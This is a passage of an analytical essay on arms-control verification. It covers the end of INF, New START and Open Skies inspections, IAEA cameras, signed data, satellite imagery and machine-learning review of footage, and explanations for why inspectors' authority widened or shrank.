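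The INF Treaty stayed in force for 18 years after its inspections ended. The United States accused Russia of building and deploying a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Continuing the inspections might not have settled the dispute, because inspectors could visit only listed sites, and a government breaking the treaty would have been unlikely to list new ones.

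The pandemic stopped New START's inspections in March 2020. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended them. According to ScheerPost (2022), in a commentary critical of American policy, Russia said that Washington was seeking an advantage by demanding access to Russian sites while denying Russian inspectors access to American ones. Russia suspended its participation in the whole treaty in February 2023. When New START expired on 5 February 2026, American inspectors had not visited a Russian nuclear base for almost six years.

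## The Open Skies Treaty, 1955–2021

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet planes photograph each other's country, so that neither could prepare a surprise attack unnoticed. In a broadcast after the summit, he said the flights could start an inspection system that the two governments might "possibly develop into a broader one". A treaty based on his idea eventually allowed such flights over territory from Vancouver to Vladivostok, but the inspections hardly broadened, and the United States and Russia have both left the treaty.

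Dunay, in *The Treaty on Open Skies in Force*, found no record of major preparation behind the 1955 proposal. The proposal suited the United States better than the Soviet Union, because American planners lacked accurate information on Soviet targets and American society was already far more open. Premier Nikolai Bulganin replied that both countries were large enough to hide anything, and that the plan ignored forces stationed abroad. Moscow also said the flights would be used for spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. Eisenhower had meanwhile approved the U-2 spy plane, which flew over the Soviet Union without permission 24 times between 1956 and 1960, according to *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999), a US Defense Department history. Both superpowers then acquired reconnaissance satellites and needed overflights less.

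### Weaker cameras in exchange for open territory

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, partly to test whether Gorbachev's new openness was genuine. On the advice of Canadian Prime Minister Brian Mulroney, he included the allies on both sides, most of which had no reconnaissance satellites.

When talks opened in Ottawa in February 1990, the Soviet Union wanted low-resolution cameras, shared pictures and the right to close some areas to flights. NATO countries wanted sharper cameras and no closed areas. The United States also opposed sharing the pictures, because countries that saw them could improve their camouflage. In Budapest that spring, the Soviet side would accept cameras that could distinguish objects 30 cm apart, while the Americans insisted on 15 cm. The talks then stopped for eighteen months.

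In May 1991 Hungary and Romania went ahead without the others, agreeing that each could fly over the other four times a year. They were uneasy neighbours, largely because of the Hungarian minority in Romania. Flights began that summer and showed that the idea could work on a small scale with modest aircraft. The example may have helped the larger talks, but the collapse of Soviet power that autumn probably helped much more.

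The Soviet Union agreed in Vienna in November 1991 to open its whole territory. The final text kept the Soviet limit of 30 cm on image resolution, gave every member a right to the pictures, and let the country being observed insist on using its own plane. Twenty-five states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

The treaty thus limits how much detail the cameras can capture rather than where the planes can fly. Jones (2021), who served in Canada's delegation, explains in *Making a Better Treaty on Open Skies* that negotiators wanted pictures good enough to tell a tank from a truck. At a resolution of 30 cm, a tank 3.5 metres wide spans about a dozen distinguishable points, enough to show its shape but little of its equipment. Clear and Block say the pictures reveal types of aircraft but not exact models. A host could therefore open a base without revealing much about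 its technology, while an army massing near a border would still be visible. Members could use only sensors that all of them could buy, which reduced the American technical advantage. The superpowers gave up little by accepting weak cameras, since their satellites could capture more detail.

These limits were not enough by themselves. Soviet negotiators had already proposed the 30 cm limit in 1990, when they still wanted closed areas.

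Russia and Belarus ratified the treaty only in November 2001, and it took effect on 1 January 2002. Members had used the delay to practise, and by 1999 the United States had taken part in more than 30 trial flights.

### One flight, from request to shared pictures

Each member must accept a certain number of flights a year, called its passive quota, and may not make more flights than that over other members. *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) sets the quota at 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal. Members negotiate each autumn over who will fly where. The first allocation gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and let Hungary and Romania each fly once over the other.

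Suppose it is 2003 and Norway, which has two flights over Russia and Belarus, wants to photograph a garrison in northern Russia. It needs a plane of a certified type, its own or another member's. During certification, which any member may join, experts work out how low each camera may fly before its pictures become too sharp. For a given camera, the smallest distance it can distinguish grows in proportion to height:

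Ground resolution = resolution at 1 km × height in km

The treaty limits cameras to a resolution of 30 cm, so a sharper camera must be used from higher up and gives no finer detail. A camera that resolves 10 cm from 1 km up reaches 30 cm at 3 km, and the crew may not use it any lower. For a camera twice as sharp, the minimum height is 6 km. The limits are 50 cm for infrared scanners and 3 metres for radar.

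Norway gives Russia and all other members at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival, but does not tell them which places it will photograph. Russia may supply the plane itself if it fears hidden equipment. If Norway brings its own plane, Russian specialists can inspect it for up to eight hours.

The Norwegians hand over their route after they arrive, at least 24 hours before take-off. Russia has four hours to accept it or propose changes. It may object because of bad weather, an unusable airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but it cannot put any place off limits, even for national security. Unless Russia agrees otherwise, the plane may not circle over the garrison or cross its own path. It must also stay at least 10 km from the border of any neighbouring state outside the treaty. The Norwegians have 96 hours from their arrival to complete the flight.

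Two Russian monitors and an interpreter fly with the observing crew, along with one more monitor for each sensor station. The crew may not transmit any pictures. After the flight, both sides watch as the film goes into sealed containers. Russia receives a copy, and any other member can buy one. Portugal could obtain pictures of a Russian garrison this way without owning a plane or a satellite. Russia would find it hard to call the pictures forgeries, because its monitors had watched the crew take them.

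### Did the mandate ever widen?

The IAEA had been inspecting for thirty years when states signed the Open Skies Treaty, and the two systems developed separately, so the treaty was not a step toward IAEA safeguards. It granted only access authority. Members discuss compliance in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which consists of their representatives and decides by consensus, so a member accused of a breach can block any finding against it. No independent body can rule on breaches, and the treaty contains no penalties.

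Access under the treaty grew in the first years on a fixed schedule. Until the end of 2005, members had to accept only 75% of their full quotas, crews could use infrared scanners only with the host's agreement, and a host that supplied the plane could equip it with only basic cameras. Negotiators had written these stages into the 1992 text, so the later stages did not depend on how well the earlier ones went.

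In practice the new sensors came more slowly. The *Final Document of the Second Review Conference* (2010), published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), shows that members were still working on the decisions needed to certify every permitted sensor type. Bell and Wier (2019) report in *Open Skies Treaty* that in August 2018 the US Congress passed restrictions that would virtually force the United States to oppose other members' use of infrared or radar.

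The move to digital cameras left the mandate unchanged. Film was becoming scarce and expensive, so in 2010 members began preparing to replace it. They certified a Russian An-30 with digital cameras in 2014, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and kept the 30 cm limit. The United States still blocked the certification of a newer Russian plane with digital sensors in September 2018, though it later relented. Some American officials feared that Russia could extract more information from digital pictures by processing them. Bell and Wier reply that Russia could do the same with pictures from commercial satellites.

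Proposals for new uses of the flights made less progress. The treaty's preamble mentions environmental protection, and members considered using the flights for this and for disaster relief at their first review conference (OSCE 2005). Five years later they were still calling for further discussion. Jones suggested in 2021 that planes carry air samplers to look for traces of nuclear tests or chemical weapons, but by then the treaty was losing its two largest members.

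Flights during crises were more successful. The treaty allowed international bodies to request extra flights over a member that consented. Ukraine invited such flights over its territory during the fighting in its east, and cooperated with the United States on another in December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian ships. The flights produced pictures that governments could publish without exposing their intelligence sources. But the power to request them had been in the treaty from the start, and Russia could have refused any extra flight over its territory.

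Membership grew from 26 states in January 2002 to 34 in July 2005, and no state has joined since, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Open Skies*.

To make the treaty easy to update, the negotiators let its commission approve new or better types of sensors without sending an amendment to national parliaments. But any one government can block the approval, whereas the IAEA's Board can outvote a government that objects.

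### Kaliningrad and the Georgian border

In 2014 a Polish observation flight went back and forth over Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania, and badly disrupted civilian air traffic. The rules forbid a plane to cross its own track but allow it to fly parallel lines. Russia then limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 km. The treaty gives observation flights priority over ordinary traffic, so the disruption gave Russia little legal basis for the limit.

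The limit reduced how much of Kaliningrad a single flight could photograph, but it did not close the exclave to observation. Kaliningrad covers about 15,000 square kilometres. If a camera photographs a strip 10 km wide, a 500 km flight covers about a third of that area, and covering all of it would take 1,500 km.

The Georgian dispute arose from the rule that planes must stay 10 km from the border with a neighbour outside the treaty. In 2008 Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states. It then applied the rule to its borders with them, although nearly every other government considers them part of Georgia, which is a member. Russia could hardly lift the restriction without undermining its recognition of the two regions.

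Georgia responded by refusing Russian flights, which the treaty did not allow either. For several years, members avoided a confrontation by arranging the quotas so that Russia received no flight over Georgia. This arrangement failed in late 2017. Georgia withheld its consent to the whole allocation, and no regular flights took place in 2018. Under the treaty, a member's previous quotas carry over if the commission cannot agree on new ones, but evidently that did not keep the flights going.

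The commission did better with practical problems. By 2018 members had settled American complaints about altitude limits over Chechnya and about flights during major public events. Altitudes and dates were much easier to negotiate than sovereignty over South Ossetia.

The treaty offered no penalty, so the United States imposed its own by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and a missile-defence base in Alaska. In February 2020 Russia allowed a flight of about 505 km over Kaliningrad, which Jones reads as a sign that Russia might drop its limit on the length of flights there.

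### The American and Russian exits

The Trump administration announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty, though it said it might reconsider if Russia returned to compliance. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November. Jones argues that American accusations had hardened under Trump although Russia's conduct had not changed. Jones may be oversimplifying, since Bell and Wier say that in 2016, before Trump took office, the United States judged that Russia was not meeting its obligations.

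The administration also accused Russia of using flights to identify critical infrastructure for attack. Jones replies that American negotiators themselves insisted that planes could look at anything, and he adds that members may use the pictures for any purpose. He is right about where planes may look, but the treaty requires members to use the data "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". The American complaint was therefore stronger than he allows, although misuse would be very hard to prove.

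Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures to the United States and would let Russian planes photograph American bases in Europe. The members declined to give written guarantees, and Jones says the treaty already covered both points. Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal bill in June 2021 (Isachenkov 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). By then the Biden administration had decided not to rejoin. At a conference of members that July, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said, "The train has left" (Arms Control Association, *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*). Russia's membership ended on 18 December 2021.

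The treaty still has 32 members. All but four (Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine) belong to NATO, so most flights now take place between allies. Bosnia's defence ministry announced a German-led flight over the country for May 2026 (Avaz, *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“*) and another for September, using a Romanian An-30 (RTV Slon, *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH*). The flights keep crews in practice and armed forces in contact, but members can't use the treaty to observe Russia.

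### Better satellites or worse politics?

One explanation for the decline is that satellites made the planes unnecessary. By the mid-2010s, commercial satellites could take pictures about as detailed as the treaty allowed, without the host's permission or a foreign crew on board. The American planes dated from the 1960s, and in 2017 the United States failed to complete about a third of its planned missions over Russia.

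Defenders of the treaty answer that planes can fly below clouds and choose their routes, while satellites follow predictable orbits. Bell and Wier add that a host gets only 24 hours' notice of a flight, against three or four days for a satellite pass. This comparison somewhat overstates the planes' advantage, because the host knows at least four days ahead that a flight is coming, but not its route. The stronger argument concerns trust, because Russian officers could watch the pictures being taken on treaty flights but cannot do so for the commercial pictures that governments buy.

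The number of flights also suggests that satellites had not replaced them. Members made about 670 flights up to June 2010, roughly 80 a year, and averaged nearly 90 a year from then until early 2019, even with no regular flights in 2018. European governments were buying new planes and sensors, and several publicly regretted the American withdrawal.

Political breakdown explains the timing of the withdrawals better than satellites do. The disputes that did the most damage arose from Russia's conflicts with its neighbours, the Trump administration was also leaving other arms control agreements, and Russia left after the United States did. Satellites probably made it easier for Washington to leave, but in 1992 American satellites could already see more than the treaty's cameras, and the United States still joined.

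## Cameras, satellites and machine learning in IAEA safeguards

The IAEA moved from film to digital cameras, started buying satellite pictures and began using machine learning. The only new treaty language it obtained for these changes was an article on communications in the Additional Protocol. It has had more freedom to adopt new tools than the Open Skies Treaty allowed, because any member of that treaty could block a new type of sensor.

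INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, requires the IAEA to "take full account of technological developments" in safeguards and to use instruments to follow the flow of nuclear material as far as "present or future technology permits". The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 outside experts, cites the first of these clauses to support adopting AI.

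The legal basis still differs from tool to tool:

| Tool | Legal basis | What a state can object to or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA use its own seals and surveillance equipment | Where the equipment goes; a state can also remove it, as Iran did |
| Unattended measurement | INFCIRC/153's clauses on instruments and independent measurement | Interference with the plant, cost, exposure of industrial data |
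| Remote data transmission | An arrangement with the state, or Article 14 of the Additional Protocol | Data leaving the country, commercial secrets |
| Commercial satellite images | None needed, because nobody enters the country | How the IAEA uses the images |
| Software that sorts footage and published sources | None needed, if the IAEA already holds the material lawfully | Hidden errors or bias in what reaches the analysts |

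### Seals, cameras and unattended instruments

The traditional IAEA seal is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire, and inspectors have to send it back to headquarters for checking. The Agency is gradually replacing it with a seal that inspectors can check on the spot. Electronic seals record when someone opens them. By mid-2025 the newest electronic model was in use at eight facilities in four states, according to the IAEA.

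Early surveillance cameras used film. Suppose one took a picture every 20 minutes. A cartridge of 3,600 frames would last 50 days, and then an inspector would have to collect it and look through the frames. If a crew took 15 minutes to move a fuel cask past the camera, the camera would miss the move one time in four. Digital cameras can take pictures far more often, but inspectors then have many more to review.

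Other instruments measure nuclear material while no inspector is present. The United States has given the IAEA a system that can measure the enrichment and uranium-235 content of cylinders at centrifuge plants. The Agency plans to rely heavily on unattended measurement at a Japanese plant that will make fuel from plutonium and uranium. It has also authorised a partly autonomous robot that checks used fuel in storage ponds by the faint blue light the fuel gives off, which reduces inspectors' exposure to radiation.

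Many of these devices now send their data directly to IAEA offices. In a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA needs the government's cooperation to set up such a link. Article 14 of the Additional Protocol obliges states that accept it to permit and protect transmissions from the IAEA's devices, including unattended ones, though the IAEA must take account of commercial secrets.

The IAEA has expanded remote monitoring without reducing inspectors' time in the field. Its totals for 2019 and 2023 show that the number of remotely monitored facilities rose from 140 to 165, while inspectors' days in the field rose from 13,140 to 14,302. Remote monitoring devices seem to have been most valuable where inspectors had trouble getting in. In Ukraine, they helped the IAEA keep track of nuclear material at facilities that the war made hard to reach.

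### How both sides can trust a camera

Suppose the IAEA installs its own camera in a fuel store that Norland controls. The IAEA needs to know that the pictures come from that camera and that nobody has altered them. Norland needs to know that the camera records and transmits only what the two sides agreed, and that it does not disturb the plant.

The IAEA can put the camera in a sealed housing that shows damage if someone opens it. Inside, the camera adds a digital signature to each picture. It first computes a short code, called a hash, from the picture, the time and a serial number. Changing any of these would change the hash. The camera then signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the housing:

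Signature = Sign(private key, hash(picture, time, serial number))

The IAEA checks the signature with a matching public key. If Norland substitutes an old picture, the time will be wrong. If it deletes picture 4,812, the serial numbers will jump from 4,811 to 4,813.

This arrangement also protects Norland. The camera can send readable pictures with signatures attached, so Norland can look at everything that leaves the building. Norland can also hold the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. With a single shared key, anyone able to check a signature could also forge one, so the IAEA would have to keep the key from Norland.

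Norland may still worry about hidden hardware. The IAEA could bring four identical cameras and let Norland pick one to install and another to take apart. If all four contained a hidden microphone, Norland would have a good chance of finding it. The IAEA would not put the dismantled camera back into use, because Norland could have altered it.

Some national and regional authorities supply cameras that they share with the IAEA. Sharing saves money, but authentication is harder when the equipment comes from the state under inspection. The IAEA must confirm that the supplier cannot change the Agency's copy of the data.

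A valid signature shows which camera took a picture but not whether the scene was genuine, since someone could hold a photograph in front of the lens. A second camera or a radiation detector makes this harder. A signature also does nothing to ease Norland's fear, created by American spying through the Iraq inspections, that someone in Vienna will pass the pictures to a hostile government.

Norland can also unplug the camera. The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time in 2024–2025, but that figure covers technical failures and would not include a deliberate removal such as Iran's in 2022, which broke the continuity of knowledge.

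### Satellite images and published sources

The IAEA can buy commercial satellite images without any state's permission, and it acquired 1,768 of them in 2023. Its analysts can now also stream images online, choose them directly from a supplier's catalogue, and use radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. Buying its own images makes the Agency less dependent on its members' intelligence services, which partly answers critics of the state-level concept. But satellite companies need licences from their own governments, so the Agency is not fully independent.

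Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* describes how the Agency used images and public information to report on North Korean nuclear facilities it could not enter. The Agency can identify a new building or a working cooling system this way, but it cannot establish how much plutonium is inside.

Researchers are trying to automate the search for changes in satellite images. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) tested a statistical method on images of Natanz, where Iran has been building an underground centrifuge assembly plant. The method used three colour bands from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, covering December 2019 to July 2024, to find where and when construction took place above ground.

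Each Sentinel-2 pixel covers about 10 metres by 10 metres, so the pictures can show a large new building but not a car. Shadows, dust and seasons also change the colour of pixels, so the method looks for neighbouring pixels that change together. If the errors in 25 neighbouring pixels are independent, averaging the pixels reduces random noise to a fifth of its level in one pixel, which makes a real change over the whole block easier to detect.

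The study is a useful demonstration on a real nuclear site, but it was an academic test rather than an IAEA deployment. Sharp reference pictures of Natanz from those years are fairly scarce, so the software's accuracy is hard to calculate. The IAEA's 2025 workshop recommended that the Agency build its own benchmarks to test satellite-analysis models under the conditions safeguards analysts face. Governments can also adapt by building under roofs or underground, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a technological arms race between hiding nuclear work and revealing it.

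Document search is closer to routine use. Twice a day, the IAEA's Open Source Information System, as Krawec describes it, collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is to safeguards. This ranking affects what analysts are likely to read first. The analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting tags and deciding which items stay in the database.

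The IAEA has also introduced a chatbot, mainly for administrative support, that runs offline on the agency's own computers. The experts at the 2025 workshop warned that language models produce convincing but false answers, and suggested making them cite the documents they draw on. That would help catch invented references but not forged documents. Generative AI also makes forgeries easier to produce, so a government that wanted to cast suspicion on a rival could plant large numbers of them in open sources.

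### Software that reviews surveillance footage

Machine learning has gone furthest in surveillance review. Inspectors had long used motion detection, which flags a picture when enough of it changes, so a passing worker can trigger it as easily as a fuel cask. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks trained to recognise casks carrying used fuel from ponds to dry storage at Canadian-designed CANDU power stations. The team, all from the IAEA, reported accuracy "far superior" to motion detection. The software runs automatically on data from remote cameras and can start filling in the inspector's report.

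By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised this kind of review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It approved the software site by site, an example of giving a machine a task in stages. But the software only finds passages of video for an inspector, who still interprets them.

EURATOM, whose inspectors work alongside the IAEA's in the European Union, is introducing a related tool. It can cut the number of events that inspectors must review over six months from 700 to 11, according to *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Inspectors train the software and then test it at length. The IAEA plans to build the tool into its own review software.

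The 98% reduction measures how much work the tool saves but not what it misses, since software that flagged no events would achieve a 100% reduction. The Joint Research Centre claims that the tool still spots "everything that matters" but publishes no miss rate.

Showing that the miss rate is low takes a lot of test events. If software misses a share m of relevant events, its chance of catching all of n events is:

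(1 − m)ⁿ

EURATOM would need roughly 300 genuine events without a miss to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%, because a system that misses 1% of events has about a 5% chance of catching all 300. If all 11 flagged events in the example were genuine, collecting 300 from the same cameras would take more than 13 years. Pooling results from many plants would be faster, and inspectors could also stage events.

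Even a good result would mostly show how well the software handles ordinary movements. Someone stealing fuel might use an unfamiliar container or wait for poor light, and there are hardly any real examples of such thefts to train the software on. When software reduces 700 events to 11, an inspector may never look at the other 689. EURATOM's inspectors keep control of the outcome, as the Joint Research Centre stresses, but their control over those 689 events depends on how often they check a sample of them.

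### One million pictures

Small error rates produce many mistakes when nearly all the pictures are innocent. Ten cameras taking a picture every five minutes would produce about a million pictures a year. Suppose that 10 of these show an undeclared fuel movement, and that the software flags 90% of such pictures and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones:

Correct flags = 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

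Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct, even though the software classifies 99% of innocent pictures correctly. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%.

The same software could still be very useful to an inspector. She could check 10,000 flagged pictures in about 28 hours at ten seconds each, whereas checking all one million would take about 278 hours even at one second each. A false alarm would waste ten seconds of her time. But if each flag counted as an official finding, Norland would face about 10,000 false accusations a year from ten cameras, and the IAEA has more than 1,300 cameras.

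Requiring two devices to agree would reduce false alarms. If a radiation detector had the same error rates as the camera software and made its errors independently, false alarms would fall from 10,000 to about 100. But both devices would detect only 81% of the real movements, so the IAEA would miss more of them. The errors may also not be independent, because a legitimate delivery could set off both devices.

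For the IAEA, missing a diversion of nuclear material is worse than wasting an inspector's time on a false alarm, so slides from an IAEA technical meeting on AI recommend penalising missed events. This usually means accepting more false alarms, which makes the software better at sorting footage but less suitable for issuing findings.

### Who draws the conclusion

IAEA staff draw all of the agency's safeguards conclusions. An inspector first decides whether a flagged movement matches the operator's records. A group of specialists then evaluates the state as a whole, and committees review the group's evaluation. Each year, separate teams recheck the evaluations of selected states.

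The 2025 workshop summary states that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions", and that people must keep control of findings. The summary represents the participants' views and will inform internal IAEA policy, but it is not a legal rule. Some of its technical reasons may soon be outdated. For example, it describes AI as producing patterns without reasoning, which already looks too simple a description of the models of late 2026. But even as models improve, someone will still need to answer for an accusation against a government.

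The IAEA can already use software output as evidence, so using more of it as evidence requires no legal change. Letting software recommend a conclusion for officials to approve would probably require only a new internal policy, because INFCIRC/153 leaves the Agency to decide how it reaches conclusions. Governments would probably still demand a say, as they did over the state-level concept.

Replacing the human decision would be much harder. The Statute makes inspectors responsible for determining compliance, so letting software alone determine it would require either an amendment or a very strained reading of "inspectors". Even then, the software's output would count only as a finding by the Secretariat. Under the Statute, only the Board can make the finding that triggers a report to the Security Council, and governments would have to give up that decision separately.

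Software could more easily support the weaker statement that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. A signed log might show that Norland's camera stopped for three days and that a seal opened during the gap. That would show the record was incomplete, without anyone having to identify a stolen cask in a picture. But someone would still have to ask Norland whether there had been a power cut, check the answer, and decide whether measuring the fuel again could settle the matter.

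## What made authority grow, stall or shrink: the cases compared

The IAEA could adopt most of its cameras and software under rights it already had. The cases in this table changed the rights themselves.

| Case | What widened | How long it took | Trigger | Who consented | What they received | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific safeguards | Access, from one research reactor to most kinds of nuclear plant | 1959–1968 | Reactor sales, then a Soviet change of policy | Buyers | Reactors and fuel | No |
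| Comprehensive safeguards | Access to all peaceful nuclear material; a lower standard of proof for findings | 1965–1971 | Fear of more nuclear-armed states | NPT members without nuclear weapons | Similar limits on rivals; restricted routine inspections | By North Korea; largely by Iran in practice since 2025 |
| Supply conditions | Access, from listed items to whole countries | 1974–1992 | India's nuclear test | Buyers such as Argentina | Nuclear trade | Exemption for India in 2008 |
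| Post-war Iraq | Access everywhere; supervision of destruction | Months in 1991 | Military defeat | Iraq, under duress | A ceasefire and the prospect of selling oil freely | Inspectors left in 1998 and 2003 |
| Additional Protocol | Access beyond declared material; the broader conclusion | 1991–1997 | Iraq's secret programme | Each state that accepts it | Protection of secrets; often fewer routine inspections | By Iran in 2006 and 2021 |
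| Iran's 2015 deal | Daily access to enrichment; access to centrifuge workshops | 2002–2016 | Exposure of hidden plants, then sanctions | Iran | Sanctions relief | In 2021 |
| Soviet–American inspections | Access, from private seismic stations to monitors living beside a missile factory | 1986–1988 | Gorbachev's new policy | Both governments | The same rights over the other side | INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001; New START's stopped in 2020 |
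| Open Skies | Flights over whole territories, with little growth afterwards | 1989–1992 | The end of the Cold War | All members | Flights of their own and shared pictures | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |

These changes have three main explanations. Inspectors may have earned more authority through good work, a shock may have exposed a gap in what they could see, or governments may have traded access for something they wanted, sometimes under pressure.

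### Did good work earn inspectors more authority?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the best case for earned authority. It points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. A weak system creates legal precedents and lets governments find out, at little risk, whether an inspection method harms them. START fits this account because its negotiators could learn from three years of INF inspections. Environmental sampling also fits, since the IAEA tried it out before its Board approved it.

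But Baker works backward from the strongest systems and so leaves out weak ones that stayed weak. Open Skies crews flew 80 to 90 missions a year without gaining a broader mandate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal inspections.

Earned trust also does not easily explain the largest increases in authority. Soviet leaders accepted missile inspections in principle before the first Stockholm inspection. The Additional Protocol followed the IAEA's worst failure, and Baker agrees that Iraq's near-success in building a nuclear weapon drove governments to strengthen the system. Once governments wanted more inspection, inspectors' good work seems to have influenced which methods those governments accepted.

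Competent work did not protect inspectors from losing access either. The IAEA was monitoring Iran's enrichment competently when Iran cut back the agency's rights in 2021. The reversal in Iraq comes closest to a loss of trust in inspectors, but the problem there was that American intelligence abused the inspections by using UN teams as cover, not that the inspectors did poor work.

### Shocks that exposed a gap

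Shocks explain the Additional Protocol and the rules nuclear exporters adopted after India's test much better than earned trust does. They do not explain the first safeguards in Japan or the INF Treaty, neither of which followed a newly exposed failure of inspection. The Cuban missile crisis did push leaders towards the NPT, but through fear of nuclear war rather than a failure of inspection.

Mayhew compares four attempts to improve IAEA safeguards, asking whether each reacted to events or anticipated them. He classes the Additional Protocol as reactive and integrated safeguards as a mixture. The other two, which he classes as proactive, had opposite results.

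The 2005 revision of the small quantities protocol is the clearest case of governments closing a gap in safeguards without a scandal. IAEA staff had informally discussed the weakness in the old text a decade earlier, during Programme 93+2. When they took it to the Board, they proposed either abolishing these protocols or rewriting them. Governments discussed whether to act before any particular country had exploited the weakness, and the Board decided within months to rewrite the text. However, the new text bound only the states that accepted it.

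The other was Committee 25. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a smuggling network for nuclear weapons technology. A week later President George W. Bush proposed a special committee of the IAEA's Board to strengthen safeguards. The Board created it in June 2005 but allowed it only to make recommendations. The staff gave it proposals on laboratories, satellite images and information about nuclear purchases. Members argued about the cost, could not agree to set up working groups, and were still asking for a programme of work as the committee neared its end. It finished in 2007 without agreeing on any recommendations.

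Mayhew calls Committee 25 proactive because a member state initiated it, but by his own account the United States was responding to Khan's confession. The case therefore looks more like a shock that failed to expand the IAEA's authority. Mayhew blames the failure on a vague mandate, anger over slow disarmament, and the political effects of the American invasion of Iraq. Committee 24, which negotiated the Additional Protocol, began with a draft text and after years of consultation. Four cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but a shock evidently needs a worked-out remedy and governments willing to accept it before it can expand authority.

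Biological weapons are another counterexample. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention until defectors exposed it. This revealed as large a gap as Iraq's programme had, but governments still did not create an inspectorate. The United States rejected one proposed verification method partly to protect commercial information.

### Bargains and pressure

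Every case in the table involved a bargain, and even Iraq had the prospect of selling oil freely. But negotiators trade something in almost any agreement, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that bargains explain inspectors' authority. A better test is whether inspectors' access depends on what the state gets in return. Argentina refused full inspection while West Germany and Switzerland were willing to sell to it without that condition. Iran stopped allowing extra inspections after the United States restored sanctions. In the 1960s, America's partners disliked IAEA inspectors but accepted them because they needed American supplies.

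Bargaining explains Open Skies less well, since its two largest members left even though members were still receiving flights and pictures. It also explains little about timing, because a government may accept a trade that its predecessor refused. Khrushchev and Gorbachev could both have exchanged inspections for inspections, but only Gorbachev did. Argentina accepted full inspections after civilians had replaced its generals. Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by New Books Network, that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

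The cases therefore best fit a combined explanation, in which shocks or new leaders made governments want more inspection, and bargaining decided who accepted it and on what terms. The inspectors' own track record mattered less.

### Why inspection can reveal too much

Governments often fail to make arms control agreements that would benefit both sides. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

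Their model shows where the minimum comes from. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a country keeps its promise if

(s + d × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − C

Here s is the chance that a year's secret work succeeds, d is the chance of detecting work that has not yet succeeded, and R is the reward for compliance, which the country loses if its cheating becomes known. G is the country's gain from success, and C is the cost of the work.

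Suppose a bomb would be worth 100 to Norland, a year's work costs 2, and the reward is worth 20. If the work has a 10% chance of success, the right-hand side is 8 and monitoring must have at least a 33% chance of detecting the work. If better engineers raise the chance of success to 20%, the required detection rate rises to about 88%.

Now suppose that any inspections that detect more than 60% of attempts would also show a rival how to defeat Norland's air defences. Norland can safely accept inspections that detect 33% of attempts, but not ones that detect 88%. So only the less capable Norland gets an agreement, even though both the less and the more capable Norland would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

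Naval treaties between the world wars fit the argument. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the great powers limited them without inspections. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspectors. Britain opposed this partly because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", much as Khrushchev later worried about showing how few missiles he had.

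Coe and Vaynman also find that a proposed freeze on nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded later, once satellites could verify compliance. On the INF Treaty, they argue that inspections became acceptable when negotiators designed them to reveal less and Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly hid incompetence. This helps explain why so much of the wider access in the table came with limits on what inspectors can learn, such as managed access and weak cameras.

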